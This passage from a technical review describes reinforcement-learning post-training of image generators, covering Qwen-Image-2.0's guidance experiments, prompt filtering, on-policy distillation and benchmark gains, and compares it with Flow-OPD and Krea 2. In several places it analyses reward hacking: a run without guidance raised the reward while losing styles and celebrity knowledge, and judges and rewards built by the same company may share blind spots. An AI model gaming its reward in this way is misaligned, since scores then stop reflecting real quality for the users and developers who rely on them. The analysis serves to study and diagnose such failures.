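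That explanation is plausible, since over-saturated colours and exaggerated textures appear late in denoising. But training at fewer noise levels also means less training per image, which alone could slow reward hacking. The report includes no run with an equally small set of low-noise levels, which would separate the two effects. It also gives the losses for both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT but does not specify which one the team used. The deterministic sampler suggests DiffusionNFT, which trains on finished images and needs no random steps.

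Another choice concerned classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the velocities predicted with and without the prompt:

v_guided = v_without + s × (v_with − v_without)

The strength s is usually above 1. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using guidance in training:

- **Guidance in both sampling and updates.** Training became unstable, and the images eventually collapsed into incoherent output.
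- **No guidance at all.** The reward rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its command of artistic styles and could no longer draw well-known celebrities.
- **Guidance in sampling only.** Training stayed stable and the model kept these abilities, so the team adopted this version.

The run without guidance is a clear case of reward hacking, because none of the rewards measured what the model was losing. An alignment scorer might detect a wrong celebrity, but only if the training prompts named celebrities and the scorer could recognize their faces. The evidence is again sample images, here for four prompts.

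Xu and colleagues also filtered the prompts before training. The base model made a group of images for each prompt, and the filter dropped the prompt if the gap between the highest and lowest combined reward was too small. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would drop a prompt whose images scored 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 but keep one whose images scored 2.5, 3.1, 3.8 and 4.4. This removes prompts on which the model always does well or always fails. The filter may also keep some prompts only because the scorer is noisy, since noise widens the gap too. Because the filter uses the combined reward, a prompt can pass when one reward varies widely and the others hardly vary.

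Scoring every image with several large models could have slowed training considerably, so the reward models ran on separate servers. The training program sent them finished images in the background while it generated the next ones.

### Merging two specialised models

The copy trained for generation could become worse at editing, and the copy trained for editing worse at generation. Xu and colleagues combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from both copies as teachers:

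1. The student, which starts as a copy of the base model, makes an image with the deterministic sampler. The program saves every intermediate image.
2. At each saved point, the teacher for that task predicts a velocity from the same noisy image.
3. An update moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's.

The loss is the squared difference between the predictions, summed over the student's own trajectory:

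loss = Σ ‖v_student(x_t, t, c) − v_teacher(x_t, t, c)‖²

Using the student's trajectory matters because the student's mistakes lead to noisy images that the teacher's trajectories might never contain. The teacher provides targets for continuing from those images. This stage needs no reward models, and because every step has its own target, a final score has to be divided among many steps only when training the teachers.

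The teachers use guidance and the student does not. The student therefore learns to produce the guided velocity directly, which makes generation cheaper.

Xu and colleagues justify the loss with a known bound on the Wasserstein distance W₂, which measures how far one distribution of images would have to move to become the other:

W₂ ≤ √(∫ E‖v_student − v_teacher‖² dt) × exp(∫ L_t dt)

L_t limits how sharply the teacher's velocity can change when the noisy image changes a little. Training reduces only the first factor. The second can be very large, for example about 148 if L_t averages 5. The bound therefore explains why matching velocities is a sensible goal, but does not guarantee that the student's images will be close to the teacher's.

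The alternative was to train one model on all five rewards at once. In the sample images, this mixed model did better than the base model, but the distilled model had sharper details and followed prompts better. In edits, the mixed model still changed faces so that they looked less like the original person.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, report numbers for a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As they added text-accuracy, PickScore and DeQA rewards to a GenEval reward, the GenEval score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, then 0.82, then 0.73. They then trained separate teachers and distilled them into one student. In some runs, the student started from a model that merged the teachers' weights.

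| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| Separate teachers, each on its own task | 0.94 | 0.92 | 4.23 | 23.19 |
| Mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| Mixed rewards, from merged teachers | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Distillation, from merged teachers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |
| Distillation, from a supervised start | 0.91 | 0.92 | 4.29 | 21.83 |

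With the same merged starting point, distillation beat mixed rewards on all four measures and came close to the teachers or passed them. When the student began from a supervised start instead, it kept almost none of the PickScore gain. Fang and colleagues also used the teacher trained for image quality to guide the student on every prompt, while the mixed-reward runs had no such guide.

These results support distillation over mixing all rewards. However, Fang and colleagues gave most teachers a single reward, while each Qwen teacher still had to balance two or three. The joint training by Zhang and colleagues also showed that mixing rewards can work.

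### Results

The main automatic test was *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 prompts developed with professional artists. A vision-language model trained on more than 130,000 images rated by 80 art-school graduates judges the results. It checks up to 56 details of each image and gives 0 for a failure, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work.

| Area | Base model | After training | Gain |
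|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

Against the same 17 other models, the overall score would have moved Qwen-Image-2.0 from ninth place to fifth. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led with 64.69.

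The judge's ranking of 18 models agreed closely with that of human experts, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But those models' scores span more than 16 points, so the agreement does little to show whether experts would notice a gain of 2.61. The judge, the reward models and the generator come from the same company, and the judge and most of the reward models are Qwen vision-language models. The judge and reward models may miss the same flaws, in which case training could raise the benchmark score without improving the images to match.

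Human votes are better evidence. In public arenas, users choose between two images without knowing which models made them, and their choices determine an Elo rating. Training raised the rating from 1115 to 1193 for generation and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. On the standard Elo scale, gains of 78 and 93 points mean that people would prefer the trained model's image in about 61% and 63% of comparisons with the base model. Ratings rose in all eight generation categories, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91).

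These figures do not isolate the effect of any single reward, because they compare the base model with the result of the whole process, including prompt filtering, the changed use of guidance and distillation. No run left out one reward and kept the rest. The pattern of gains reveals little about individual rewards, because the smallest gains were in aesthetics and alignment, the two areas with a reward of their own. The largest were in creative generation (which includes lettering and graphic design) and real-world fidelity, which no reward targeted directly.

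The portrait reward, for example, checks fingers and body proportions, yet anatomy remained a weakness of every model on the benchmark, and the best score for anatomical fidelity was 20.9. Without a run that omitted this reward, we can't tell whether it had little effect or kept the model from doing even worse.

### Krea 2: similar rewards, different choices

In the same month, *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) described a comparable stage for the image-generation company Krea's own generator. This stage used a GRPO-style method with four rewards: aesthetics, prompt-following, text rendering, and freedom from artifacts. The report gives no measurements for it, so it is useful mainly for showing which choices Krea made.

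Lee and colleagues added the artifact reward after finding that a model trained only with rewards for aesthetics and prompt-following could produce images that looked good at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General vision-language models often missed these defects, as they did in the UCLA study of reward hacking, so the team trained a separate detector. For prompt-following, they split each prompt into requirements that a model can check one by one, whereas Qwen uses the same list of priorities for every prompt.

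Krea trained its aesthetic scorer on choices between pairs of images, using the Bradley-Terry loss, whereas Qwen preferred absolute ratings. Krea's alternative was a vision-language model that compares two images directly and picks the better one. Such a model can make more use of reasoning, but it takes more compute to run and can be biased by the order of the images. Both of Krea's methods rely on comparisons, so it did not test absolute ratings, and the two reports don't contradict each other on this point.

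Krea and Qwen disagree about guidance. Krea trained without it throughout, so that the training images came from the same distribution that the updates changed. Lee and colleagues report that unguided images quickly became almost as good as guided ones, and mention no loss of styles or knowledge like the one Qwen saw. Krea's model had already had a separate stage of preference training, which may have made it less dependent on guidance. Both teams dropped prompts whose images scored too much alike, but Krea kept checking during training, while Qwen filtered once at the start.

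Krea also used image rewards to train a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. Rewarded only for image quality, such a model tends to give every prompt the same safe style, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for variety among the images. When they gradually reduced its weight, variety collapsed. They also included safety checks to stop the language model from adding unacceptable content that the user had not requested. Because violations are rare, they used these checks as a gate on the total reward instead of adding them to the other rewards. Krea has since published a report on training Krea 3, an image-editing model.
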